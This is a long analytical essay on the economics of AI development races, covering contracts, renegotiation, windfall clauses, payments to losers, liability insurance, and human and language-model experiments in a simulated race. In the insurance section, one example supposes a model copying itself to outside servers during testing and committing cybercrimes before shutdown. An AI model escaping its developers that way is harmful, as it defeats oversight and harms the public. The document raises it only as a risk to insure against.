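Public contracts can fail too, if the parties can renegotiate them. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The contract commits the firm to producing so much that a newcomer would lose money. But if the newcomer enters anyway, the high output also hurts the firm, so the firm and its workers can both gain by cutting production and sharing the savings. If they have the same information, they can agree to do this. The newcomer foresees the agreement, so the contract doesn't deter it from entering.

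The prize for deploying first has the same weakness. Suppose A has signed a contract for the prize, but B has already gone fast. The outsider expects to pay 3 if A goes fast too, and nothing if A is careful. Being careful costs A only 1, so the outsider can offer A 2 to be careful, and both A and the outsider gain. B can foresee this and go fast despite A's contract.

The parties can't prevent later changes to the contract just by adding a clause that forbids them. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) explain in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* that courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. They quote Justice Cardozo, who wrote "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" in his 1919 judgment in an American case.

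Private information can make renegotiation harder. In Dewatripont's model, the firm or its workers may know something after entry that the other side doesn't. For example, if only the firm knows how strong demand is, it could claim that demand is weak to get a cheaper deal from the workers. A new contract has to discourage such lies, and the terms that do so can leave output higher than the two sides would otherwise choose. When they do, part of the original commitment survives and still helps deter entry.

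*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) finds a similar effect with debt. A firm with large debts may produce aggressively, because its owners keep the profits in good times while creditors bear part of the losses in bad times. But if firms can secretly buy back their debt just before choosing output, and everyone has the same information, they buy back all of it. They wait until then because rivals would notice an earlier purchase and produce more. If issuing the debt costs anything, firms don't issue it.

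The outcome changes if one firm privately learns whether its prospects are good or bad. A firm with bad prospects would overpay if it bought back all its debt, because creditors would demand what the debt would be worth if its prospects were good. It therefore leaves some debt outstanding to convince them that its prospects are bad, and they sell the rest for less. The rival can't see which kind of firm it faces, but it knows that some debt may remain, so it produces less.

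### When the outsider knows too little to agree

A contract may also survive renegotiation because the outsider doesn't know what the rival did. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows this with another bargaining game. A responder earns 1 by accepting a low offer, 3 by accepting a generous one and nothing by refusing. Before the offer, it signs a contract to pay an outsider 1 more if it accepts than if it refuses. Accepting a low offer now leaves the responder no better off than refusing, so it can credibly refuse, and the proposer makes the generous offer.

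If the proposer made a low offer anyway, the responder would want the third party to reduce the payment so that accepting became worthwhile. But the third party can't see the offer, and a responder that had received the generous offer would also ask for a reduction, so the third party can reasonably refuse. A flat payment that left the third party better off whether the offer was low or generous would cost the responder more than it gained.

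The same protection fails in another of their games, where the signer can offer the third party an extra 0.5 that makes it better off whatever the rival did. The third party accepts, so the commitment no longer holds. The commitment would also fail in the bargaining game if the third party could see the offer. In an AI race, an outsider can usually see when a rival launches a system, so the outsider's ignorance won't protect a contract that depends on launch dates. Ignorance might protect a contract that depends on something harder to observe, such as how thoroughly the rival tested.

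Private information may protect only part of a threat from renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* describes a newcomer that earns 2 if the established firm accommodates it and loses 1 if the firm fights. The newcomer doesn't know whether the firm's costs are high or low. A contract to fight in both cases doesn't survive renegotiation, and a high-cost firm ends up accommodating. Even if a low-cost firm would still fight, the newcomer stays out only when it puts the chance of low costs above two-thirds.

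Spreading the arrangement over several outsiders may also help. *Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2003) studies firms that delegate decisions to other companies under contracts that are secret or open to renegotiation. It shows that delegation can still work as a commitment if and only if the firm delegates to several companies with separate owners. Each company considers how the firm might later rewrite the others' contracts, which limits the terms it will accept. The resulting behaviour can be more or less aggressive. By analogy, a developer's commitment might last longer if several independent insurers shared its cover, but insurers don't usually make the decisions that companies make in this model.

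Attar and colleagues propose a technical way to prevent renegotiation between an employer and a worker whose effort is hidden. If the employer offers new terms, the worker can privately report the offer to the mechanism that runs the original contract. The mechanism then tosses a coin, shows only the worker the result, and improves or worsens the worker's original terms accordingly. The worker accepts the employer's offer only if the original terms have become worse. This makes offering new terms unprofitable, so the employer doesn't try. The messages must stay private during renegotiation but become verifiable when the original contract is carried out, and the paper shows that existing smart-contract software can do this. The model has no rival, so it doesn't establish that the method would preserve a commitment in a race.

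### The outsider who profits from failure

A secret payment between the developer and the outsider is a particular problem for the bond because the bond relies on the outsider as a budget breaker. Holmström developed this idea for teams whose members produce something together but can't prove how hard each worked.

Suppose two people each decide whether to work. Each person's work adds 6 to their joint output and costs that person 4. If they split the output equally, each person gets only 3 from their own work, so neither works, although each would gain 2 if both did. Holmström proved that in such a team no way of dividing the whole output among the members produces the efficient level of effort. A person who slacks saves the full cost of the work but bears only part of the lost output.

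A harsher contract solves the problem if the members cannot rewrite it. If output reaches 12, each member receives 6, and if it falls short, neither receives anything. A member that slacks now loses the 2 it would have gained by working. But if output is only 6, the members would rather share it than throw it away, so they would cancel the penalty. Holmström's solution is to give the forfeited output to an outsider, who then has a reason to insist on the original terms. The outsider breaks the budget, meaning that the members no longer divide everything among themselves.

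Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that the outsider now wants output to fall short. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this temptation can make the scheme not credible. In the example, the outsider collects 6 if one person slacks, while that person gives up only 2. The outsider can secretly pay the person 3 to slack, and both gain. Eswaran and Kotwal use this problem to explain why employers more often rely on supervision, even though it uses resources that a budget breaker would save.

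The same deal undoes the bond in the running example. Suppose A has signed the bond of 10 per accident and its rival is careful.

| What A does | A earns | The outsider earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fast, no secret payment | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Fast, secret payment of 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

If A goes fast, the expected forfeit rises from 1 to 4, so A loses 1 and the outsider gains 3. Any secret payment of between 1 and 3 from the outsider to A therefore makes both better off, but the rival and the public are worse off. These amounts are the same if the rival also goes fast, so both developers have reason to make such deals. If both do, the race returns to "both fast" and a social total of −2.

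A larger bond doesn't solve the problem. If A forfeits 20 per accident, going fast costs A 4 and gains the outsider 6, so both benefit if the outsider pays A 5 to go fast. The forfeit only moves money between them, so whatever its size, their combined gain is the 2 that A would have gained by going fast without a bond. The outsider also doesn't need to see how fast A is going. If the forfeit is 10 per accident, the outsider could secretly agree to return 5 of it each time. A would then expect to earn 7 by going fast and 6.5 by being careful, and the outsider would expect to gain 1.

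Rasmusen suggests a way to do without an outsider if the team members dislike risk. When output falls short, a random draw picks one member to receive everything, while all the others pay a penalty. This risk deters slacking if the members are averse enough to risk or have enough to lose. The draw has to happen at once, before the members can agree to cancel it. Among AI developers, however, the winner would receive a rival's money after an accident, so a developer that expected to win might welcome accidents.

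### Reporting the secret deal

Baliga and Sjöström show that an outsider can be useful even if it would take bribes. Their main assumption is that secret side deals face the same limits as the main contract. A side deal needs its own judge or arbitrator to enforce it, and that person can't see the private messages and payments under the main contract.

They find that in a team whose output is public, an outsider adds nothing if the contract ties payments only to output, because a side deal can be tied to output as well, just as the secret refund above was tied to accidents. A whistle-blowing clause solves this by letting the outsider privately tell the main contract's judge about a side deal. The judge then punishes the team member who made it. The side deal's judge can't find out whether the outsider reported it, so the side deal can't penalise the outsider for doing so. For any side deal,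 there is an equilibrium in which the outsider reports it, and a team member who expects this won't make one.

Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, replies that side deals can often depend on the same messages as the main contract. For example, two people could agree that whoever departs from an agreed statement in court must pay the other a large sum. A team member and the outsider can then act as a single player. Bull proves that under this assumption, adding an outsider doesn't change which levels of effort a contract can bring about. The outsider also doesn't help if the side deal can depend on the final payments under the main contract but not on the messages.

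Bull thinks side deals can realistically use the same messages in most settings. The disagreement is therefore largely about what can be kept secret. For an AI developer's bond, a whistle-blowing clause would need a regulator or arbitrator who can receive a report without the developer being able to prove who made it. Even a visible fine could defeat the clause, because the side deal could require the outsider to compensate the developer for it.

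### Choosing an outsider who loses from accidents

A better protection is to choose an outsider with no reason to want an accident. Suppose the law makes A pay victims 10 for each accident, and an insurer covers 3 of that for a fixed premium. If A goes fast, it gains 2 but expects to pay 2.1 more to victims, while the insurer expects to pay 0.9 more. Together they expect to lose 1, so no secret payment between them can make both better off.

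The advantage of insurance is that compensation to victims is a loss for A and the insurer combined. When A forfeits a bond to an outsider, the money only moves from one party to the other. A bond would have the same advantage if the forfeited money went to victims who had no part in the deal. In both cases, A and the outsider must be able to pay.

Renegotiation with an insurer can even make a developer more careful. If the insurer covers the full 10 for a fixed premium, A gains 2 by going fast and the insurer loses 3. The insurer would do better to pay A 2.5 to be careful, if it could check that A was careful.

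Public filing would let rivals see these contracts, and it could limit secret rewriting if amendments took effect only after rivals had time to see them and respond. Without that delay, the parties could amend the contract just before deployment, as firms in Fulghieri and Nagarajan's model buy back their debt just before choosing output. But filing would also make it easier for a developer to commit publicly to speed, for example by signing a contract that pays it a prize for deploying first. A regulator that had to approve each contract and amendment could reject such terms, although it might still miss an undisclosed payment.

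## What happens when outcome-sharing is added to a model of the AI race?

The running example gives developers only two choices, careful and fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models each developer as choosing how much safety to give up. Later work adds to this model a promise to share the winner's prize, and the same equations show what happens when an outsider receives the share or pays the loser.

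### How the runner-up limits the leader's safety

Each team has a capability c, which measures how quickly it could build the first powerful AI without precautions. It then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

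Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then earns about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it earns (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. So the leader can still win with a safety level of up to Δ/e, or with full safety if Δ is at least e.

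With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. The leader expects to earn 0.25 and the runner-up 0.05. If enmity were 0.4, the leader's safety would double to 0.5.

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, because the top two are usually closer in capability. If enmity is 1, capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every team knows all of them, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risks are 50% and 80%. Publishing contracts may help rivals commit, but publishing capabilities can make this race more dangerous. The opposite can hold in a race that unfolds over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

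The exact limit of Δ/e also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a safe loser a similar payoff but makes the winner uncertain, so the extra speed from a small cut in safety improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The formula predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

### Sharing the winner's prize

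Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, a pledge to give extreme profits to good causes, to this race. This introduces two new numbers. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, here d, measures how little the firms value the donation. If d is 0, the firms value a donated dollar as much as the winner values a dollar it keeps, and if d is 1, they don't value it at all.

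Success is now worth (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) to the winner, which simplifies to 1 − τd. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), because it still resents the profit its rival keeps but values the donation as much as the winner does. Two factors summarise the change:

- Payoffs shrink by a factor of 1 − τd. This affects winner and loser alike, so it doesn't change how they race.
- Enmity shrinks by a factor of (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the leader can afford more safety before the runner-up tries to overtake.

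The table applies these factors to the race above, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Safety | Leader expects | Runner-up expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Five-sixths | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| All | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging five-sixths of the prize, which raises its chance of having any prize from 25% to 100%. Pledging more would cost the leader money without making it any safer.

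### Who joins, and who would rather leave

Bova and colleagues distinguish early pledges, which firms make before they know who leads, from late pledges, which they make afterward. An early pledge must cover the whole prize to guarantee full safety, because the eventual lead could be tiny. Their main example has two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. In it, firms still gain from a full pledge if donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, like the all-or-nothing clause described earlier.

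Firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. They will make a full early pledge if their donation enmity is at most 1 minus what they expect to earn without the pledge, and they expect to earn little from a race that probably ends in disaster. With enough competitors, firms will join even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than see it donated.

A late pledge can be smaller because the firms know the lead. In the race in the table, the leader would accept a suitable late pledge at any donation enmity up to 0.8. Above 0.5, though, a small pledge can make the leader worse off. At 0.6, pledging half the prize raises safety to 0.35 but cuts the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.245.

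Bova and colleagues' equations suggest that a leader who knows its position would often prefer no pledge to a full one. They nevertheless conclude that early pledges are credible, since firms that learn their positions would usually still want a clause. Under a full pledge in their main example, where donation enmity is 0.4, the leader earns 0.6. It would therefore prefer no pledge whenever its safety without one would be above 0.6, which requires a lead above 0.3. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 differ by more than that about 72% of the time. In 56% of all draws, the leader would be fully safe without the pledge, so the pledge only costs it money.

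The runner-up would refuse to release the leader, because it earns 0.6 with the pledge and at most 0.5 without it. The pledge can therefore last if ending it requires everyone's consent, but not if each firm can leave on its own. Even a binding pledge may be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues note that the clause's original proposers worried that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

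### When an outsider keeps the share

The clause makes the race safer because the loser values where the money goes. Suppose half the prize goes instead to an outsider whose gain the developers don't value, so that donation enmity is 1. Bova and colleagues don't report this case, but it can be calculated from the model. Payoffs halve, but the factor that scales enmity is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so safety stays at 0.25. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the runner-up's falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

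An investor could pay the leader 0.125 in advance for half its prize. This would compensate the leader but leave the race just as dangerous. Giving an outsider a stake in success makes developers safer only if the stake changes the difference between winning and losing.

The result depends on where the loser's payoff comes from. In the model, it comes from the profit the winner keeps, so it shrinks when an outsider takes half of that profit. If the loser instead earned a fixed 0.2 from its own smaller business, the outsider's share would reduce only the reward for winning. The runner-up would then overtake only if 0.5(s − 0.2) exceeded 0.2s, and safety would rise to 0.33. A charge on winning can therefore slow a race even if the money goes to someone the developers don't care about.

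### Paying the loser

An outsider could also narrow the gap between winning and losing by paying the loser 0.3 whenever the winner's project succeeds. In the same race, the loser would then get 0.5 instead of 0.2, so effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. By the same formula, safety would rise to 0.40. Each developer's expected payoff would rise by 0.15, to 0.40 for the leader and 0.20 for the runner-up.

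The outsider has a 40% chance of paying 0.3, so its expected cost is 0.12. The developers could cover this by paying 0.06 each in advance, and each would still gain 0.09. As with the earlier contracts, paying in advance doesn't change how they race.

However, this arrangement gives the outsider an incentive to reduce safety, because it keeps the fees after a disaster and pays out only after a success. If the runner-up overtakes, the winner's safety falls from 0.40 to about 0.20, and the outsider's expected payment falls from 0.12 to 0.06. The runner-up earns about 0.20 either way, so the outsider could persuade it to overtake with a small secret payment. A leader that expected such deals would have to cut its safety to 0.28, which would remove most of the benefit.

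A custodian with no stake would avoid this problem. It could collect the full 0.3 in advance and give it to victims if there were a disaster. But each developer would then pay 0.15, the same amount it gains from the arrangement, so the developers would only break even.

Payments to losers may also attract firms that have no hope of winning. A firm far behind would expect 0.12 for taking part, and four losers would cost the outsider 0.48 instead of 0.12. Stronger entrants would do more harm because they would shrink the average lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, that lead is one-third with two firms and one-sixth with five. At those leads, the payment raises safety from 0.42 to 0.67 with two firms, but if it attracts three more, safety falls to 0.33. The contract would have to limit payment to firms that were serious competitors when they signed it.

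Tan reaches a similar conclusion about sharing the prize, using a model that treats risk differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a runner-up that holds back leaves the project to a safer team. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at the same risk, so a catastrophe costs a player the same whether it leads or follows. That cost therefore doesn't affect the decision to deploy first, but the loser's share of the prize does. Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 10 and a deployment is safe 80% of the time. With no sharing, a player races to deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, whereas a planner who counts both players' losses would wait until it was worth 6.25. By Tan's formula, giving the loser 40% of the prize makes the racers wait until 6.25 too.

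A calibrated model also provides some evidence that the prize is the right target. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories race through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The risk of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. If the contest for the prize is removed before the uncounted hazard to rivals, more than 90% of that gap closes. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

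These figures describe a hypothetical scenario rather than real companies. The paper assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to the value that would explain that choice. The contest's large share therefore depends partly on the assumed speed.

### Accidents that the winner survives

Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out the public. Suppose a disaster harms the public by an amount H, measured in units of the prize. Raising safety from 0.25 to 0.40 then reduces the expected public harm by 0.15H, so a public fund could justify the whole expected payment of 0.12 if H were above 0.8.

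But if an accident harmed only the public and left the winner with its prize, the runner-up would lose nothing by cutting its safety. It would try to overtake unless the loser's payment closed the gap of 0.8 between winning and losing, so a payment of 0.3 would not stop it. To stay ahead, the leader could then set its safety level no higher than 0.2, the size of its lead.

The running example is closer to this case, and in that example it matters who pays the loser. In the stag hunt, an outsider could make both developers careful by promising 2.1 to a careful developer whose rival was fast. Here the same promise makes being careful the better reply to a fast rival, but going fast is still the better reply to a careful one. The game becomes chicken. If the developers can settle who yields, one goes fast and the other is careful, for a social total of 4.

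Now suppose each developer pays 2.1 into a pot held by an outsider, and whoever deploys second takes the 4.2. If both developers choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of deploying second, so each breaks even on average.

| Choices | A earns without the pot | A earns with the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 |
| A fast, B careful | 8 | 5.9 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 3.1 |
| Both fast | 3 | 3 |

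A and B now each do better by 0.1 if they are careful, whatever the other does, so both are careful and the social total is 10. The pot works because the same money reduces both the reward for winning and the loss from losing. The outsider only needs to see who deployed first, and it earns nothing from an accident.

The pot also has weaknesses. Two careful developers would each prefer to deploy second, so both might hold back a useful system after they finished testing it. A third developer that hadn't paid in could overtake them. Like the all-or-nothing clause, the pot works only if both developers sign.

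### Developers that copy success

The calculations so far assume that developers work out their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, the evolutionary model by Han and colleagues described earlier, developers instead imitate whoever has done well. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move. When the race is short and the prize is large, adding conditional developers doesn't change the conditions under which safety spreads. In a long race, income earned along the way matters more, and safe and conditional developers do better.

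The short race is a dilemma only when the risk of a setback lies between the earlier limits of 33% and 78%. Let q be the chance that an unsafe developer avoids a setback. Counting only the prize, two safe developers earn 0.5 each per unit of time, and two unsafe ones, working 1.5 times as fast, earn 0.75q each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer earns 1.5q and the safe one earns nothing. Developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 0.5 exceeds 0.75q, which requires a risk above 33%. But safety beats unsafe behaviour in an evenly mixed population only if 0.5 exceeds 1.5q + 0.75q, or 2.25q, which requires a risk above 78%.

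Sharing the prize shrinks the range between those limits. If a successful winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize, the upper limit falls from 78% to 67%. If the winner gives half, the upper limit falls to 33% and the dilemma disappears. These figures are calculated from the model's payoffs and again exclude harm to bystanders.

Rivals in such models can also reward or punish each other directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers that slow down both an unsafe rival and themselves, and others that help a safe rival go faster. Throughout the dilemma range, safe behaviour is more likely to spread if the punishment is severe enough to stop both the punisher and the punished developer. But punishment can also hold back development where the risk is low enough that developers as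 a group gain from speed. Rewards for safe conduct avoid that problem. This favours contracts that pay for good results over contracts that penalise speed when the size of the risk is unknown, provided that someone will fund the rewards.

### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. Two participants each represented a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

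Unsafe choices also increased the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. For a player who was unsafe in every round, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants and excluded the first round. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

The experimenters predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The lack of response reduced players' earnings, since over the expected nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each, while two who were always unsafe at the 90% level would earn about 7 each.

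The odds that a player made an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent had made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafely if both players had just chosen safely, but this result was only just statistically significant, and a simpler version of the analysis found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses and warn against treating them as causal.

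Models with rational developers often predict that behavior switches suddenly once a penalty passes a threshold, such as the 6.7 per accident needed for the bond in the running example. The experiment suggests that real choices may change much more gradually, so a contract set just above the threshold could fail. It also suggests that developers may show more restraint when they see a rival do so, even where the simple prisoner's dilemma predicts no response. But the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, and companies with boards and advisers may calculate more carefully. The participants also had no contracts to sign, and their unsafe choices put nobody else at risk.

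### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves were distributed differently from people's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The human records covered all eleven, while those from most of the models covered only a few.

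Neither group behaved as the evolutionary model predicts. With its standard settings, the model predicts that developers choose unsafe development 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the human results better by assuming much more random behaviour, but that assumption also makes the model less useful for predicting how a particular contract would work.

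The language models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. In the models tested with a range of assigned personalities, switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its rate of unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules were the same. A trial of a bond or a pot with simulated developers could therefore give opposite answers depending on which model played and how the instructions described the company.

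## When does liability insurance make developers more careful, and when less?

As shown earlier, developers that owe 10 for every accident choose to be careful, because rushing adds 3 to their expected bill and gains them only 2. Full cover at a fixed premium makes them rush again. In other cases, whether insurance makes developers more or less careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium and on what a developer would have had to pay without cover.

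### Four versions of the race

The table shows what one developer expects to earn when its rival is in the same position.

| Situation | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Both careful |
| Full cover, premium of 4 for everyone | 2 | 4 | −3 | −1 | Both fast |
| Uninsured, with assets of only 3 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | Both fast |
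| Compulsory full cover, premium of 1 if careful and 4 if fast | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Both careful |

The first two rows repeat the earlier cases. Insurance can't improve on the first, where liability alone makes both developers careful.

In the second row, the insurer expects to pay 4 for each fast deployment, so it must charge 4 to break even, and each developer ends up with −1.

A developer that doesn't mind risk wouldn't choose to buy this policy. Against a careful rival it would earn 5 by staying uninsured and careful, but only 4 by buying the policy and going fast. But it may have little choice. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling to large businesses.

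The insurer may also charge too little. At any premium below 3, a developer does better by buying the policy and going fast than by staying uninsured and careful. Suppose the premium is 2. A developer that buys the policy while its rival stays uninsured earns 6 instead of 5. If both buy, both go fast and earn 1 each, and the insurer loses 2 on each policy. Underpriced insurance therefore creates a new prisoner's dilemma when developers decide whether to insure. Such prices are plausible in a new market because, according to Trout, competing insurers may undercharge to win customers and gather data on losses.

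The developers in the third row are judgment-proof, because courts can take only 3 from each. Going fast adds only 0.9 to a developer's expected liability payment, so both go fast, and 5.6 of the victims' expected loss of 8 goes uncompensated. Liability would make these developers careful only if each had assets of more than about 6.7.

In the fourth row, the law requires full cover and the insurer sets the premium by how careful the developer is. The developer now pays in advance for accidents that it couldn't have paid for afterwards. The cover has to be compulsory because, against a careful rival, a developer with assets of 3 would earn 6.8 by staying uninsured and going fast, but only 5 by insuring and being careful. Both developers still gain when both must buy cover, since each earns 5 instead of 1.8. The legal requirement has the same effect as an all-or-nothing clause.

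Insurance can make a developer careful even if the insurer doesn't have perfect information. Suppose the insurer recognises a fast deployment with probability p and otherwise charges the careful premium. A fast developer then expects to pay 1 + 3p, so being careful is worthwhile if p is above two-thirds. In an earlier example, a large deductible kept an insured developer careful. It wouldn't work here, because a developer with assets of 3 can't pay the first 7 of a loss.

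### Insurance needs a distortion to correct

Trout's general framework for cases like these begins with an ideal world in which courts work well and every firm is rational, fully informed and able to pay for the harm it causes. Liability alone then leads firms to take the efficient level of care, at which a little more precaution would cost as much as the harm it prevented. Insurance therefore can't raise welfare by changing how much care they take.

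Real firms depart from the ideal in ways that Trout calls distortions. Insurance reduces harm only if a distortion exists, insurers can correct it, and their efforts outweigh the moral hazard from the cover. In the framework, this reduction is a net regulatory effect. The fourth row of the table shows a net regulatory effect compared with the third row, but it only matches the first.

The effect of insurance also depends on the type of accident. Customers harmed by a faulty product can switch to a competitor, so developers already have some reason to prevent small, frequent faults. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and hurt people who aren't customers. In one example, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

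### Developers that can't pay

Research on pollution supports the reasoning in the third row. Trout cites two studies as strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. They are Ringleb and Wiggins's 1990 study of large, long-term hazards and Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), on bankruptcy and environmental risk in drilling. Trout also cites Boomhower's paper as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. As in the AI race, much of the damage from drilling falls on outsiders, but insurers know far more about wells than about frontier AI.

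Trout tests whether AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by asking whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt them. That is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, but many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI was harder to judge because it would have needed new money from investors, who might have been scared off. Trout, whose earlier work treated inability to pay as the industry's main distortion, was surprised to conclude that it is not.

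That conclusion depends on the size of the accident. Harm well above $20 billion could exceed what a developer and its insurer could pay together, and a premium reflects only the part that the policy covers. In the running example, suppose a developer has no assets and its policy pays at most 5 per accident. If the premium depends on care, it is 0.5 for a careful developer and 2 for one that goes fast, and the difference of 1.5 is too small to stop the developer from going fast. If the developer also has assets of 3, going fast adds another 0.9 to its expected costs, and together the two amounts are enough to stop it.

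Owners can lose more than a firm's current assets, since bankruptcy also costs them its future profits. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this added loss strongly affects how much care a firm takes. If the main threat to the firm is a ruinous accident, it may take even more care than is efficient. If the main threat is poor sales, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. An AI startup that needs rapid growth to keep its investors is in the second position. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps such firms. Trout replies that insurers can do more than adjust premiums, for example by imposing safety standards.

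### Competition that fair premiums don't correct

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to the public, but not for the 5 that its rival loses when it goes fast. This gap does no damage in the running example, because the gain from going fast is only 2. Suppose the gain is 4, so that a fast developer earns 10 against a careful rival and each earns 5 when both are fast. Society still does best when both are careful, with a total of 10 compared with 2 when both are fast. But going fast adds only 3 to a developer's expected liability, so both go fast even if they can pay in full. Insurance with a premium of 1 for a careful developer and 4 for a fast one leads to the same result.

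Trout likewise argues, in general terms, that if insurers could act only through fair premiums, insurance would not affect distortions that come from the advantage of being first. A developer would face the same choice as before but would pay in regular instalments. Trout therefore relies on insurers to set minimum safety standards and invest in safety themselves, arguing that they are suited to this because they don't care which of their customers wins.

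An insurer that refused to cover fast deployments would make developers careful again in this variant, if the law required them to be insured. But it isn't clear why an insurer would refuse, since a fast developer is willing to pay a premium of 4, which fully covers the expected cost. One possible reason is that a single huge claim could bankrupt the insurer. Trout reports that insurers work hard to reduce catastrophic risks they can't exclude, and that solvency rules strengthen this motive. This reason is weaker for accidents that an insurer can easily afford.

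A related problem is that rivals can often copy the results of safety research. Suppose a new testing method costs 0.8 to develop and cuts the accident risk of any careful developer from 10% to 5%. Two careful developers would each save 0.5 in expected liability, so neither would pay for the method alone, although together they would save 1. An insurer that covered both could keep the full saving of 1 until it next lowered its premiums. Trout points to an institute that car insurers fund jointly, but calls such cooperation the exception. Trout also doubts that insurers would fund speculative ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products.

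### Bailouts and optimism

A government may rescue a company that it considers vital, or pay for the clean-up itself. This weakens liability in the same way as a lack of assets. In the running example, if a developer expects the government to bear half the cost of each accident, going fast adds only 1.5 to its expected bill, so it goes fast. It does so whenever the government's expected share exceeds one-third.

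Some governments charge for this protection, but the price often doesn't depend on the risk. Trout reports that the American schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged roughly flat rates, and that researchers have found signs of moral hazard among insurers under the terrorism scheme. Both schemes still led private insurers to take on more of the risk, because they made the government's share explicit. Whether developers should expect a rescue is uncertain, because a serious AI accident might instead lead to strict new regulation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

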